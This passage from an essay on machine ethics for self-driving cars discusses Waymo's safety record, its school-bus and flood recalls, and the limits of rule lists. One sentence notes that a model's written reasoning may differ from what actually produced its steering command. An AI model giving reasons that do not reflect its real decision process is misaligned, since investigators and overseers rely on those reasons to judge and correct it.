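A third approach has the car put its reasoning into words before it acts. The slower part of Waymo's system already does something similar by sending the driving model hints about what a scene means. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, the slower part can signal that the car should take another route.

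Waymo finds these models too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space on their own, so they can't decide whether to brake for a running child. But a car waiting at a school bus has plenty of time. The model could write "the stop arm is out, so I must stay here even though I may be blocking the bus", and a checker could look for that conclusion before letting the car move.

Written reasoning gives investigators something to read and comes close to meeting James Moor's test of whether a machine can justify its decisions. But it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The model may describe a scene wrongly, and Thirumalai warned that even the best AI models still hallucinate. The written reasons may also differ from what produced the steering command. Even sound reasoning can lead to a bad result if the priorities are wrong. In the recalled software, moving off followed logically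 from the assessment that the car was in the way.

### Good conduct without moral rules

A developer could reply that explicit moral rules are unnecessary because good sensors and training can protect pedestrians through what Moor called implicit ethics. The injury record is the best evidence for this view.

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks would predict, whoever was at fault. Quartz (2026) reported 93 per cent fewer over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the comparison group is human drivers in the same areas over the same period.

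Waymo's data up to June 2026 cover about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The company reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about 3 instead of 58. A count of 3 is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be between 85 and 99 per cent, even assuming the human figure is exact. The figure for pedestrians is less certain than the figure for all injuries because it is based on fewer crashes.

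An outside study found a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but in Austin its rate was higher than that of human drivers.

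These results make it hard to argue that a car needs explicit moral rules to be safer than a typical driver. Rules may still contribute, because Waymo's cars also have a validation layer that enforces traffic laws, and the data can't separate its effect from that of the learned models. Injury statistics also miss some of the dangerous behavior that rules are meant to prevent. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind its recall, so its injury figures don't reflect the times its cars passed school buses while children were getting on and off.

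### What the mileage cannot show

Critics have several objections to the safety claims. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. That is one per 64 million miles, while American drivers average about one death per 80 million. But two crashes are too few to show which is safer, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The cars could be more than four times as deadly as human drivers or less than a sixth as deadly.

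Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, accepted that the company had driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles, over which average American drivers would cause about 25 deaths. Over the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by June, those drivers would have caused between three and four.

Another complaint is that Waymo's miles differ from those of human drivers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. This is a good objection to comparisons with the national death rate, but it applies less to Waymo's injury figures, which compare its cars with people driving in the same areas. Koopman pointed out that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, which reduces injuries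 to occupants. An empty car can still injure a pedestrian, so this has little effect on the pedestrian figures.

Koopman suggested resetting the mile count after each major software change, because a new version could suddenly be much worse. The school bus recall supports his concern. A release that improved one component caused a new kind of violation within weeks, when the fleet had already driven more than 100 million miles. But a strict reset would leave every version with too few miles to judge, so regulators also need tests that don't require waiting for injuries, such as checking whether each new version stops for a school bus.

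Outsiders also depend on companies to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash rates can be compared only for operators that do. Missy Cummings of George Mason University points out that a fleet's record includes the work of remote staff, whose role companies seldom describe in full. If robotaxis lead people to travel more by car, total injuries could rise even as injuries per mile fall.

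### Can a finite list be enough?

In 2014 Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics might work in narrow settings but couldn't guarantee ethical behaviour in complex, open-ended ones. A common form of this worry is that no finite list of rules covers every situation.

The school bus is a poor example of that problem. Legislators had foreseen the situation and put a rule for it in the traffic code, and the car running the recalled software had already begun to follow that rule, so a longer list of rules wouldn't have helped. Liu made a similar point about autonomous cars in general, estimating that about 95 per cent of their accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for people.

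But the recall does support a subtler version of the objection, that each new rule may conflict with any of the old ones. Censi and colleagues thought a city would need about 200 rules, which form about 19,900 pairs. One such pair is "stop for school buses" and "make way for priority vehicles". Some conflicts appear only when another part of the software changes, as this one did. An engineer can settle many conflicts in advance by ranking the rules, and can use automated tests to look for the rest, but nobody can be sure of having found them all.

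Other incidents more closely resemble a gap in the list of rules. In May 2026 Waymo recalled software that could detect a flooded lane but, on faster roads, might slow down without stopping for it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Training doesn't avoid this problem, since a learned model's training data also includes only a finite number of floods.

The usual remedy is a default action, such as stopping and asking for help, for situations that no rule covers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze when the traffic lights went dark and jammed major junctions. On the street in Austin three weeks later, the car was right to stop, but the help it received was wrong. A default therefore has to depend on where the car is. Beside a school bus, a car that is unsure can wait until the stop arm folds, which delays it by a minute or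 so. In the middle of a junction, where it may be blocking an ambulance, it needs a way to move off slowly. Engineers can list the main kinds of place where a car might have to wait, even though they can't list every reason it might become confused.
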